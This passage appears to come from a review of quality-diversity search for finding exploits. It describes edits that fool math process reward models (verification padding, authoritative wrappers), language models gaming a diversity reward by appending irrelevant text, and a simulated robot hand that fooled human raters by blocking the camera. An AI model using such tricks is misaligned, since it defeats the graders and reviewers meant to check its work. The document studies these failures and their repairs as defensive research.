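| Confident conclusion | gives a plausible wrong answer and an unjustified, confident conclusion | how much concluding text it adds |
| Verification padding | adds fluent checking steps around the wrong answer | how many steps it adds |
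| Authoritative wrapper | surrounds the wrong answer with formal mathematical language | how dense that language is |
| Nearby overwrite | changes the final number and leaves the rest alone | how far the number moves |
| Repeated assertion | repeats the wrong answer as if that supported it | how many times it repeats it |

For each solution, the search tried one edit of each type and then made 40 mutations. Each mutation changed the edit type or moved the magnitude up or down one level.

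Shihab and Afrin mainly targeted Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using 107 correct solutions to grade-school problems. This grader scores each step separately, so its users have to combine the step scores into one number. When Shihab and Afrin took the mean, the search found 44 exploits, which affected 18 of the 107 problems and filled 10 of the 25 niches. The largest raised the score by 0.294. When they took the lowest step score instead, the search found one exploit.

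### Why padding raises a mean but not a minimum

Suppose that a solution has $k$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r$, and that an edit adds $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar u$. The mean for the whole solution then changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r).$$

The average rises whenever the added steps score above it. The minimum becomes $\min(r_{\min}, u_{\min})$, the lower of the old minimum and the lowest added score, so extra steps can never raise it.

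In an invented example, a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. An edit puts a wrong answer in the last step, whose score falls to 0.3. The mean drops to 0.70, so the grader has detected the mistake. The edit then adds six checking steps that score 0.95 each, which raises the mean by $\frac{6}{10} \times (0.95 - 0.70) = 0.15$.

| Version | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
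| Correct solution | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answer in the last step | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer and three checking steps | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer and six checking steps | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Three extra steps are enough to rank the wrong solution above the correct one. The minimum still reflects the bad step, no matter how much padding follows it.

Padding worked even when it didn't sound like careful checking. Shihab and Afrin tested five plainer edits, all of which added 2 to the final number. Three also damaged the reasoning, for instance by dropping a step or swapping two numbers, and the other two added filler or restated the goal. The search found 47 exploits, all from the two edits that added text. Any harmless-looking steps could dilute the bad one, even without a false argument to support it.

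Taking the minimum doesn't make a grader safe in general. An edit can rewrite the lowest-scoring step, and a grader may give high scores to steps that are wrong. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the search found 41 exploits with the mean and 19 with the minimum. The largest gain was 0.232 with the mean and 0.020 with the minimum.

A second grader, from the RLHFlow project, had 645 exploits under the mean and 675 under the minimum, and they filled every niche. By that count it was about 15 times as vulnerable as the Qwen model. But none of its exploits under the mean gained more than 0.005, and gains that small might not change any decision. Even for the Qwen model, only 4 of the 107 problems had an exploit that gained more than 0.1.

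Shihab and Afrin excluded a third grader because the testing code had failed to read its scores and recorded every difference as zero, which made the grader appear to have no exploits.

### Whether MAP-Elites found more kinds

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with three other searches, giving each search 45 evaluations per solution. One pursued only the highest gain, one tried edits at random, and one worked through all the niches. They later repeated the comparison on 54 problems and also measured the best gain on each.

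| Search | Niches with an exploit, first comparison | Niches with an exploit, second comparison | Average best gain, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Highest gain only | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |
| Random edits | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Every niche | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |

The search for the highest gain found exploits in far fewer niches, which supports the claim that diversity finds more kinds of exploits. It also found weaker exploits on average, perhaps because it kept refining a type of edit that didn't work on the problem. But random edits did about as well as MAP-Elites, and trying every niche did slightly better. Here the benefit came from spreading the evaluations over the grid, and breeding from earlier exploits added nothing measurable.

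This grid was unusually easy to cover. With 45 evaluations for 25 niches, a search can try them all and have 20 evaluations left. It can also go straight to any niche, because it chooses the type and magnitude of each edit. Shihab and Afrin therefore don't claim that MAP-Elites is the better search at this scale. They value the archive as a record of the combinations tried and their results.

Separate niches can also hold the same kind of exploit. Verification padding alone has five niches, one for each amount of text. The ten niches with exploits must include at least two types of edit, but several of the other types also add text and may have worked the same way. In a later experiment on half the problems, all 20 exploits the search found were verification padding.

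### Searching for failures on purpose

Random search does much worse when it can't choose a niche directly. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested a system that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle on a table the person wants and moves towards it. The search controlled the bottles' positions and a simulated user's path, and each scenario was scored by the time the robot took, up to a limit of ten seconds.

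The descriptor recorded how far apart the bottles were, along with either how far the user strayed from a straight path or how rational the user's movements looked. Each method tried 10,000 scenarios per run, with five runs per setting. CMA-ES, the conventional optimizer in the comparison, maximized only the time. The table gives coverage.

| Features | MAP-Elites | Random search | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
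| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 62.8% | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| Distance and straying, two bottles | 63.0% | 48.4% | 38.9% |
| Distance and straying, three bottles | 57.4% | 41.9% | 34.5% |

These figures include scenarios in which the robot succeeded, so they measure the range of situations, not the number of failures. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled niches gives the average time, which in the first row of the table is about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.2 for random search and 7.3 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES found harder scenarios, but in far fewer niches.

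Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute random search's low coverage to how the features depend on the settings. The search could displace each of five intermediate points on a user's path. A user looks rational only if all five displacements are small, which random draws seldom produce. MAP-Elites could start from a fairly rational user and make small changes. For distance and straying, a sampler written to draw both quantities evenly might also have narrowed the gap. Rationality is harder to sample because it depends on how the robot moves during the trial.

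The archive revealed that the robot sometimes failed even when the user steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood behind the other, the robot got stuck at the nearer one on its way to the farther one. A search for the single worst scenario would have been of little use here, because the worst case is obviously a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way and never reaches the bottle.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which dropped near any bottle and made the robot too confident that it had found the right one. When they removed that part of the function, the robot reached the correct bottle. A real user could also have freed the robot by pushing the joystick as hard as possible. They reproduced such scenarios with a real arm and joystick, so the fault was in the system rather than the simulator.

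Breeding from earlier finds also helped in a simulated football game. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method called MADRID to search for starting positions from which TiZero would play badly. TiZero is a program that had trained for 45 days to control a team of players. Each niche combined one of 160 starting areas for the ball with one of 51 other programs: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots.

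The score was TiZero's estimated regret, the amount by which another program would have done better in its place:

$$V(\text{other program}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}).$$

Here $V(A,B)$ is 1 if team $A$ scores first, −1 if team $B$ does, and 0 if neither scores in a short period of play. Samvelyan and colleagues averaged the result over four repetitions.

With random starting positions and no archive, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was the stronger player in ordinary situations. A version that stored random positions in an archive but didn't mutate them kept up with MADRID at first and then fell behind. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker program did better than TiZero. Those positions were chosen to make TiZero fail, so the figure doesn't measure how often it fails in normal matches. With four repetitions,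 some of the apparent failures may also be due to luck, and this becomes more likely as more positions are tried.

Samvelyan and colleagues found several distinct weaknesses in TiZero by watching the highest-scoring positions. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It always sprinted, and its defenders could not stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles in situations where the other programs moved to a better position before shooting.

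These two studies are the best evidence that QD finds more kinds of failure than random or single-objective search, though the failures it found already existed in the tested systems. A tester wants to find as many failures as possible, but for someone using QD to design a robot, the same ability makes the search more likely to come across flaws in the simulator.

### What repairing most of the archive guarantees

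A tester who finds exploits in many niches may repair them and report the share of niches repaired as a measure of safety. Shihab and Afrin worked out which conclusions about safety that share can support.

Suppose that a repair covers a share $\rho$ of the niches and guarantees that no exploit there gains more than $\varepsilon$. Let $U$ be the largest possible gain in the other niches before the repair, and let $\zeta$ be the most that the repair increases the gain in any of them. If $g(c)$ is the largest gain in niche $c$ after the repair, then across $M$ niches

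$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c g(c) \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U + \zeta), \qquad \max_c g(c) \le \max(\varepsilon,\ U+\zeta).$$

The average improves as the repair covers more niches, but the worst case may not improve until the repair reaches the worst niche. If $\rho = 0.96$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $U = 0.6$ and $\zeta = 0$, the average is at most 0.043, but the worst remaining exploit may still gain 0.6.

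No formula can turn the share alone into a worst-case guarantee. If every niche holds an equally severe exploit and a perfect repair covers all but one, the remaining exploit is as severe as the worst one was at the start.

Shihab and Afrin also simulated this with 576 niches of known severity. After each search, they set the severity of every niche it had found to a small value.

| Niches repaired | Worst remaining severity |
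|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Going from 55% to 82% did not change the worst case. At 99.8%, one niche remained, and it was still about nine times as severe as the repaired ones.

A guarantee becomes possible if the tester knows how far any possible exploit can be from one that the tests covered. Let $r$ be the greatest such distance, and let $L$ be the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. If no tested exploit gains more than $\varepsilon$ after the repair, then no exploit gains more than

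$$\varepsilon + L\,r.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the limit is 0.12. Adding tests that halve the distance $r$ would lower the limit to 0.07, but adding tests only in an area already covered would leave it unchanged.

Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to the Qwen archive, setting the distance at 1 between different types of edit and 0.25 for each step in magnitude. The limit was 0.48 whether they tested the 5 worst niches or the 20 worst, because even the worst 20 missed a whole type of edit. It fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25. Even that isn't a guarantee, because $L$ was only the steepest change they had observed, and the distance treated all texts in a niche as identical, though two edits of the same type and magnitude can differ a great deal.

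### Training the grader on its own exploits

Shihab and Afrin then repaired the Qwen grader itself. They trained it briefly to give the archived exploits lower scores and ran a new search against it. That search found one exploit, with a gain of 0.0012, while the original search had found 44. On MATH-500, the number of exploits fell from 41 to zero. However, they hadn't matched the earlier and later searches problem by problem.

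A stricter experiment trained the grader on exploits from 53 problems and tested it on the other 54, running the same search before and after training. Training penalized the grader whenever it didn't score a corrupted solution below the correct original by a set margin, and discouraged it from changing its scores for ordinary correct solutions. To find out whether the archive mattered, Shihab and Afrin also trained the grader on exploits from other sources.

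| Source of the training examples | Test problems with an exploit afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 8 of 54 |
| MAP-Elites archive, three runs | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Random edits, two runs | 2 and 2 |
| Every niche, two runs | 2 and 2 |
| Strongest exploits only, two runs | 2 and 2 |
| Correct solutions only, two runs | 8 and 8 |

Training on exploits helped, since training on correct solutions changed nothing. But the diverse archive was no better a source of training examples than random edits or the strongest exploits alone. The average gain fell by 0.012 to 0.015 with the archive and by 0.016 to 0.017 with the other two.

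After training on the archive, the largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst case improved less than the count. The grader became better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate estimates of whether a solution was right. Every exploit in the training set was verification padding, so the experiment couldn't show whether learning to resist padding protects a grader against other exploits. This lack of variety may also explain why a diverse source had no advantage.

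### Exploits that a diversity reward creates

So far, the exploits would have worked whether or not anyone valued variety. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, came across one that paid only because they had rewarded it. They were trying to stop language models from giving nearly the same answer every time, a common side effect of training. For each prompt $x$, the model wrote $k$ responses, and training maximized

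$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log\det(L + I),$$

along with a term that kept the model close to its original version. Here $r(x,y_i)$ is the reward for response $y_i$, $L$ is a table of the similarities between the responses, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. The determinant is large when the responses point in many different directions in the space of meanings.

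In the mathematics task, the reward at first depended only on the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then continue with something irrelevant. For example, after working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, it went on to an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

An invented example with two responses shows why this worked. If their similarity is $s$, the determinant is $4 - s^2$. Two short, correct solutions to the same problem might have a similarity of 0.95, which gives a diversity term of $\log(4 - 0.9025) = 1.13$. Adding different irrelevant endings might lower the similarity to 0.3 and raise the term to $\log(4 - 0.09) = 1.36$, and the model loses nothing because both answers are still correct.

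The reward already had the flaw that made this possible, since it ignored anything after the answer. Without the diversity term, the extra text would have earned nothing and the flaw would probably have stayed harmless. Chen and colleagues give examples of the exploit but don't report how often it occurred.

Their first attempt at a fix multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that off-topic text would no longer raise the reward. The model then added related text instead. For example, after a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it added a new one about how long Bobby had to walk his dog. They solved the problem by replacing the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response. However, a reward model can have exploits of its own, whereas checking the final answer is simple and usually reliable.

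The measure of diversity matters too. In a test where models recommended a city to visit, the model trained without a diversity term suggested Tokyo 97 times out of 100. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the average distance between pairs of responses, two cities accounted for 85 of the 100 suggestions. Two distant clusters are enough to make the average distance high. When they rewarded the determinant instead, the model suggested 11 different cities.

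### Diversity rewards with a quality condition

Other training methods reward diversity only in responses that are already good. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for text-to-image models. In its experiments, a model trained on a reward alone exploited that reward by producing noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds, and its pictures became more alike. Diversity pressure can't have caused this exploit, because none was present.

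GARDO adds two defences. It flags the pictures whose reward is suspiciously high compared with two other scoring models, about 10% of the total, and discourages the generator from moving away from a reference model on those. It also updates the reference from time to time, so that it doesn't hold back real progress. The diversity rule is separate. If $A$ is a picture's advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average for the same description, and $d$ is its distance from the most similar picture in the group, then training uses

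$$A' = \begin{cases} A \cdot d & \text{if } A > 0,\\ A & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A picture with an advantage of 1 counts for 0.3 if $d = 0.3$ and only 0.1 if it nearly duplicates another picture. A picture with an advantage of −0.5 stays at −0.5 however unusual it is.

The next table shows results for a reward that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

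| Training | Trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Reward only | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| With the two defences | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| With the defences and the diversity rule | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The diversity rule raised both diversity and the independent quality score, so there is no sign that it created new exploits. The quality score was still below its level before training, which suggests that some exploitation remained. He and colleagues didn't report an image experiment that used the diversity rule without defences, so the rule might do more harm without them.

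*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models, called MoDA, and includes some of the missing comparisons. The model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each response earns a diversity reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five. It earns this only if its quality score reaches

$$s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s),$$

where the three values are the lowest, highest and average scores of five responses that the model gave before training. If those responses scored 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the threshold would be $4 + 0.5 \times (8 - 5.6) = 5.2$. MoDA also penalizes excessive length, faulty formatting and answers in the wrong language.

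When the team rewarded diversity alone, responses were the most varied, but accuracy was the lowest of any version and collapsed when the model answered in its numbered roles. When they added the quality and diversity rewards together, a low weight for diversity achieved little, and high weights reduced accuracy in the numbered roles. Removing the penalty for the wrong language sometimes led the model to mix languages, which lowered quality. Mixing languages is another exploit that a diversity reward can create, since it can change a response's measured meaning without adding a new idea.

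With the full method, a version of Qwen3-8B gave 40 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. Its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. One exploit remained in another model, GLM-4-9B, which learned to open its answers with needless introductions. When the team removed these, the model's quality score on one test rose from 2.74 to 3.30. They attribute the introductions to the quality reward, which favoured long answers, not to the diversity reward.

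All three of these methods use diversity as a reward while they train one model, and none keeps an archive. MAP-Elites doesn't add diversity to the score, so irrelevant text can't help a solution replace another in the same niche. But it can still help a solution enter an empty niche, as false comments did in the archive of programming puzzles.

A designer could adopt the quality condition and admit a solution to an empty niche only if it scores above a minimum. That would have kept out many of the low-scoring simple puzzles with false labels. It would also have kept out mediocre solutions that might have served as stepping stones. An exploit with a high score would still get in.

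## Leaving the final choice to people

A minimum score can't keep out a high-scoring exploit, but a person can still decline to use it. Nobody had thought to write a rule against a lens more than 20 metres thick, but a person can reject such a lens without one. People can often recognize an unwanted solution more easily than they can rule it out in advance, and an archive gives them other solutions to choose from.

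*Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018) cites an interview study by the software company Autodesk, which found that engineers, designers and architects most often ran optimization software early in a project to explore what was possible, not at the end to refine a finished design. Choosing among finished designs, instead of stating every preference beforehand, is usually called "design by shopping". The paper adds that an optimizer can "overfit" its objectives, and that an expert may see that a lower-scoring design suits the application better.

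Archives are large, which makes it hard for people to review every solution. The damaged robot's repertoire held about 13,000 gaits, and watching each one for ten seconds would take about 36 hours.

### Browsing a map of aerodynamic shapes

Drawing the archive as a coloured map is the simplest way to let people review it. In aerodynamics, filling the map is difficult because one simulation can take hours and MAP-Elites may need millions of them. Gaier and colleagues' method, Surrogate-Assisted Illumination (SAIL), replaces most of these simulations with predictions.

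1. Simulate a small, varied set of designs and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. Run MAP-Elites on the model's predictions. In each niche, keep the design with the highest sum of predicted score and a bonus for uncertainty.
3. Simulate a few designs from across this map and retrain the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation budget runs out.
5. Run MAP-Elites once more without the bonus, and show the designer the resulting map.

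SAIL used 1,000 simulations on a problem with 625 niches for different wing cross-sections. Its designs closely resembled the best ones that CMA-ES, a conventional optimizer, had found with more than 11.5 million simulations. When the team simulated SAIL's final designs, 90% of the drag predictions were within 5% of the true value.

They then designed shells for velomobiles, which are enclosed recumbent bicycles. The score was the drag at 72 km/h, and the features were the shell's volume and curvature. Smaller shells have less drag, so a search on drag alone would shrink the shell until no rider fitted inside. To prevent this with constraints, the designer would need the exact dimensions of the rider and the machinery. The map instead contains a low-drag shell at each volume, and the designer can pick one that fits or needs only small adjustments. Shells that are too small occupy their own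 niches, as the toppling towers did in the archive sorted by height.

A map can also mislead its reader. Gaier and colleagues made one map by deforming a base shell and another by describing each shell with a set of curves. On the map of deformed shells, large shells with high curvature performed worse than large, smoother ones. On the other map, the high-curvature shells had no clear disadvantage. The apparent trend came from the deformation method, which could produce few large shells with high curvature. Someone who had seen only that map might have ruled out a good type of shell.

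### Grouping elites into prototypes

Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2018), in *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*, reduced the number of designs a person has to look at by showing one example of each type.

1. Fill an archive with SAIL.
2. Place every design on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts designs with similar parameters close together.
3. Find dense clusters on this map and treat each as a class of designs.
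4. Choose a prototype from each class and show the prototypes to the user.
5. Start the next search from all members of the class whose prototype the user picked.

If $C$ is a class and each design is represented by its position on the flat map, the prototype is the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others:

$$p_C = \arg\min_{x \in C} \sum_{y \in C} \lVert x - y \rVert .$$

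Hagg and colleagues didn't use the average of the class because averaging the parameters of several good designs can produce a bad or impossible one.

They tried the method on a car's side mirror, a shape with 51 parameters, using a map of 256 niches. Each round produced 18.8 prototypes on average, few enough to inspect in minutes. They also ran five searches on wing cross-sections, each following a different class. The resulting designs were more similar to the chosen prototype than SAIL's were and performed about as well, but some still ended up in classes that had not been chosen, because mutation can move a search from one class into another. No engineer took part in these tests, and the team made the selections by fixed rules, such as following the largest classes.

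Prototypes could save a lot of work when exploits form their own class, since a person who saw one tower topple could discard all the towers. But an exploit with nearly the same parameters as a legitimate design would probably fall into that design's class, and someone who saw only the prototype would miss it. The medoid is also the most typical member of its class, while an exploit is more likely to be the highest-scoring one. Hagg and colleagues mention the highest scorer as an alternative representative, and seeing both would help someone looking for exploits.

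### Turning a selection into a penalty

To keep later searches from drifting away from the user's choice, Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, added a penalty based on what the user had rejected. Two Gaussian processes learn to predict where any new design would fall on the flat map. Let $\delta_S$ be the distance from there to the nearest design the user selected, and $\delta_R$ the distance to the nearest one the user rejected. The drift of a new design $x$ is

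$$d(x) = \frac{\delta_S}{\delta_S + \delta_R},$$

which is 0 at a selected design and 1 at a rejected one. The search then maximizes

$$f'(x) = f(x)\,\bigl(1 - w\,d(x)\bigr),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the first section's four-niche archive, a tower that covered 1.4 metres by toppling kept out a walker of similar height that covered 0.8 metres. Suppose the designer has since rejected the towers and selected the walkers, and that $w = 1$. A new tower with a drift of 0.9 now scores $1.4 \times 0.1 = 0.14$, while a walker with a drift of 0.2 scores $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The walker therefore takes the niche without the designer having to define toppling.

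Hagg and colleagues tested this in a maze whose inner ring had three exits. The archive had 900 niches for different end points, and the score rewarded the shortest route to each. The simulated user wanted only routes that left the ring by one exit, but the score did not depend on which exit a route used. A solution was a list of seven points to visit in one task and a neural network that steered a robot in the other. The table gives the median share of solutions that used the right and wrong exits.

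| Method | Lists of points: right exit | Wrong exit | Neural networks: right exit | Wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| Restarting from the selected solutions | 65% | 18% | 44% | 52% |
| Penalty | 58% | 39% | 60% | 39% |
| Both | 72% | 7% | 60% | 36% |

The combination worked well for lists of points but less well for neural networks, because a tiny change in a network's weights can send the robot through a different exit. The model compares parameters, so it can't separate two solutions that are nearly identical but behave differently. The evolved program that kept the whole KV cache, for example, differed from a legitimate one by five characters, so rejecting it would probably have penalized the legitimate program too.

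Hagg and colleagues let penalized designs enter empty niches because they thought that, early in a project, showing a poor alternative was better than showing none. Exploits that the user has rejected can therefore return wherever the archive has gaps. Displaying each elite's drift, as they suggest, would at least mark such cases. The strength of the penalty also needed tuning, and the best values were 10 for the lists and 200 for the networks. The simulated user made a single choice and followed a fixed rule, so the experiment doesn't show how the method copes with people who make mistakes or change their minds.

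### Putting similar designs side by side

Neighbouring niches in an ordinary archive can hold very different designs, since MAP-Elites compares only the features the designer chose. This makes browsing tiring. In *Smooth solution space exploration by introducing local similarity search*, Ricchiuti, Saunders and Hagg rewarded each design for resembling those in nearby niches.

In their simplest test, the designs were colours, and the features were saturation and brightness. Hue was free to vary, so the hues in an ordinary archive looked randomly scattered. The team scored each colour by how close its hue was to those of its seven nearest neighbours. The average distance from a colour to the most similar one in the archive, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.167 to 0.050. The average distance between all pairs hardly changed, from 0.380 to 0.372, so the archive became smoother without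 losing its variety.

The results were less consistent for abstract shapes. One version of the reward made neighbours much more alike but reduced the average difference between all pairs from 0.184 to 0.111. Another preserved the variety but left the archive almost as uneven as before. Ricchiuti and colleagues built a tool for exploring the archives with a slider and found that browsing still wasn't entirely smooth, but they didn't test the tool with users.

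Smoothing could make exploits harder to contain. If a tower occupies one niche, rewarding solutions for resembling their neighbours favours towers in the surrounding niches. Smoothing could also make exploits harder to notice. The soft robots that exploited a quirk of their simulator stood out as a narrow island on the map, and smoothing is designed to remove such abrupt changes.

### Legged robots on the screen and on the floor

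Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020), in *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, built an archive for engineers who were planning the next version of MAX, a walking robot more than two metres tall that weighs only about 60 kg. Six features, including leg length, mass and the number of legs, gave 15,625 niches. The score was the inverse of the cost of transport,

$$\frac{E}{m g d},$$

where $E$ is the mechanical energy that the joints use in five seconds, $m$ the robot's mass, $g$ the strength of gravity and $d$ the distance covered.

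The search filled about 55% of the niches. One design had a low body and splayed legs, and moved like a pond skater. This gait used little energy but put great stress on the structure, and the score didn't measure stress. Howard and colleagues remark that such designs may be useful only for skating over ice, and that a person can easily remove them. Removing them by hand avoids having to add stress to the score and run the search again.

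They also condensed the archive into simple formulas for the engineers. One estimates the best leg length from the other five features with an average error of 9%. For instance, robots with more legs or thicker leg walls tended to need shorter legs. The formulas came from the highest-scoring 10% of designs, so any pond skaters in that group also influenced the formulas. Removing exploits from the list of candidates afterwards doesn't undo that influence.

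In *Evolution of linkages for prototyping of linkage based robots*, Norstein, Ellefsen and colleagues (2023) went further and built their chosen designs in LEGO. Each leg of their six-legged robot was a linkage, a set of connected beams that turns a motor's rotation into a stepping movement. The team compared two ways of scoring a leg. One rewarded long steps and high lifts, and most searches using it exploited it by making legs too large to build. The other measured how closely the foot followed a path shaped like a D lying on its side, and the team used this score for the robots they built.

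They made four archives of 10,000 niches with different features. For each archive, they built the highest-scoring leg and tested it on a smooth floor and a carpet. They then reduced the archive to a map of 25 niches, looked through it and picked another leg that they thought would do better. The table shows how far each robot walked in ten seconds, averaged over five trials.

| Features of the archive | Highest-scoring leg, floor / carpet | Leg chosen from the map, floor / carpet |
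|---|---|---|
| Width and height of the foot's path | 74 / 64 cm | could not walk |
| Average beam length and foot lift | could not walk | 40 / 48 cm |
| Four measures of the leg's structure | 39 / 40 cm | 78 / 39 cm |
| Four features learned by AURORA | 62 / 59 cm | 51 / 50 cm |

Human choice did not reliably improve the robots. It nearly doubled one robot's speed on the smooth floor and replaced one leg that didn't work, but it also made one robot slower and left another unable to walk. Both failures to walk happened because the legs were too long and frail to support the robot.

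The displayed features may explain why the team avoided this problem in one case and not in the other. In the archive sorted by beam length, the team could see which legs were large and deliberately chose a smaller one. The archive sorted by the foot's path gave no direct measure of leg size, and they chose a leg that was too long. Norstein and colleagues found the beam-length archive especially easy to choose from. This is weak evidence, because the team made only one choice per archive and the builders also got better with practice.

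### Schedules for a planner in London

Workforce schedules have no shape to look at, so a planner depends entirely on the features. In *Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application*, Urquhart and Hart (2018) planned staff visits to 60 or 110 clients in London and scored each plan by the total distance travelled. After discussions with users, they chose four features: emissions, staff costs, travel costs and the share of employees travelling by car. Each feature had 20 levels, which made 160,000 niches.

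With one million evaluations each, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm found shorter routes than MAP-Elites. With five million, MAP-Elites did better on the problems with 60 clients and on two of the five with 110. Its archives commonly covered more than 70% of the niches that any run had filled, while the ordinary algorithm gave the planner little to choose from. A planner could use the archives to find a compromise between emissions and cost, for example, or to see that staff costs rise with the use of public transport because journeys take longer.

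The users said that maps of two features at a time were more helpful than a four-dimensional display, so Urquhart and Hart drew one for each of the six pairs. However, each square on such a map combines $20 \times 20 = 400$ niches. If the display shows only the best schedule in each square, an exploit can hide legitimate schedules that differ from it in the two features not shown.

More niches give users more choice but leave fewer evaluations for each niche. In *Quantifying the effects of increasing user choice in MAP-Elites*, Urquhart, Hart and Hutcheson (2019) measured this trade-off on the scheduling problem. Dividing each feature into 30 or more levels gave users the most choice, while fewer levels gave better schedules.

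Users can also find errors without inspecting schedules one by one. In *Automated, Explainable Rule Extraction from MAP-Elites archives*, Urquhart, Höhl and Hart (2021) turned archives for a city logistics problem into readable rules and included the end user in the evaluation. The rules fitted the data, but the evaluation revealed mismatches between the model the optimizer used and the one the user had assumed. Exploits come from such mismatches, so the rules could help users find a mismatch before anyone has recognized a particular exploit.

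### How reviewers make mistakes

Archives can give a careless reviewer more opportunities to accept an exploit. In the earlier archive with 12 toppling towers among its 100 elites, suppose that a reviewer starts at the top of the ranking and takes the first robot that looks acceptable. If they miss the problem in 5% of towers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they end up with a tower is

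$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

If an ordinary optimizer had returned one tower, the chance of the reviewer missing an exploit would have been 5%. Similar towers would probably fool the same person in similar ways, so the true chance for the 12 towers should lie between 5% and the figure for 12 independent decisions. Grouping the towers under one prototype would bring it back towards 5%, because the reviewer would make one decision instead of 12. Tiredness would raise it, since a person who has watched hundreds of robots is likely to miss more than 5% of exploits.

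Some behaviour misleads even an attentive reviewer. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Reviewers watched pairs of video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and their choices determined the reward. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The reviewers saw the scene from only one angle and couldn't judge depth. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made distances easier to estimate.

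This is partly a reason to have people judge solutions only after the search. In the experiment, movements that fooled the viewers earned a reward, so training made them more common. If people see the solutions only at the end, the search can't adapt to what they overlook. A hand could still end up in front of the camera, but only by accident or because that position happened to score well.

Hagg and colleagues' penalty weakens this protection, because each selection influences the next search. A user who accepted a fake grasp would start the next round with it and make similar grasps more likely to win. A designer can reduce the risk by checking the selected solutions in a way that wasn't used to select them, such as viewing the grasp from another angle or measuring whether the object left the table.

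### Fooling images as art

If every elite in an archive is an exploit, a reviewer can only reject them all. Anyone who wanted recognizable pictures would have had to reject the whole archive of images that fooled AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless submitted some of their evolved images to a juried art competition, which accepted them and gave them an award.

They also developed the method into a tool for invention called an Innovation Engine. Stanley and Lehman's novelty search needs a hand-written measure of how different two solutions are, and for images a simple measure might reward endless static. An Innovation Engine instead uses a neural network that recognises many kinds of object to pick out the interesting differences. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes how the early versions took both their niches and their score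 from the network, as the fooling experiment did. A search could therefore explore far more images than people could have judged by hand. The long-term aim was an engine that needs no labelled data or specialist knowledge.

An image that scores highly as a starfish without showing one is an exploit if the designer wanted a picture of a starfish. The competition's judges were choosing art, so the image didn't have to show a starfish to be a good choice.
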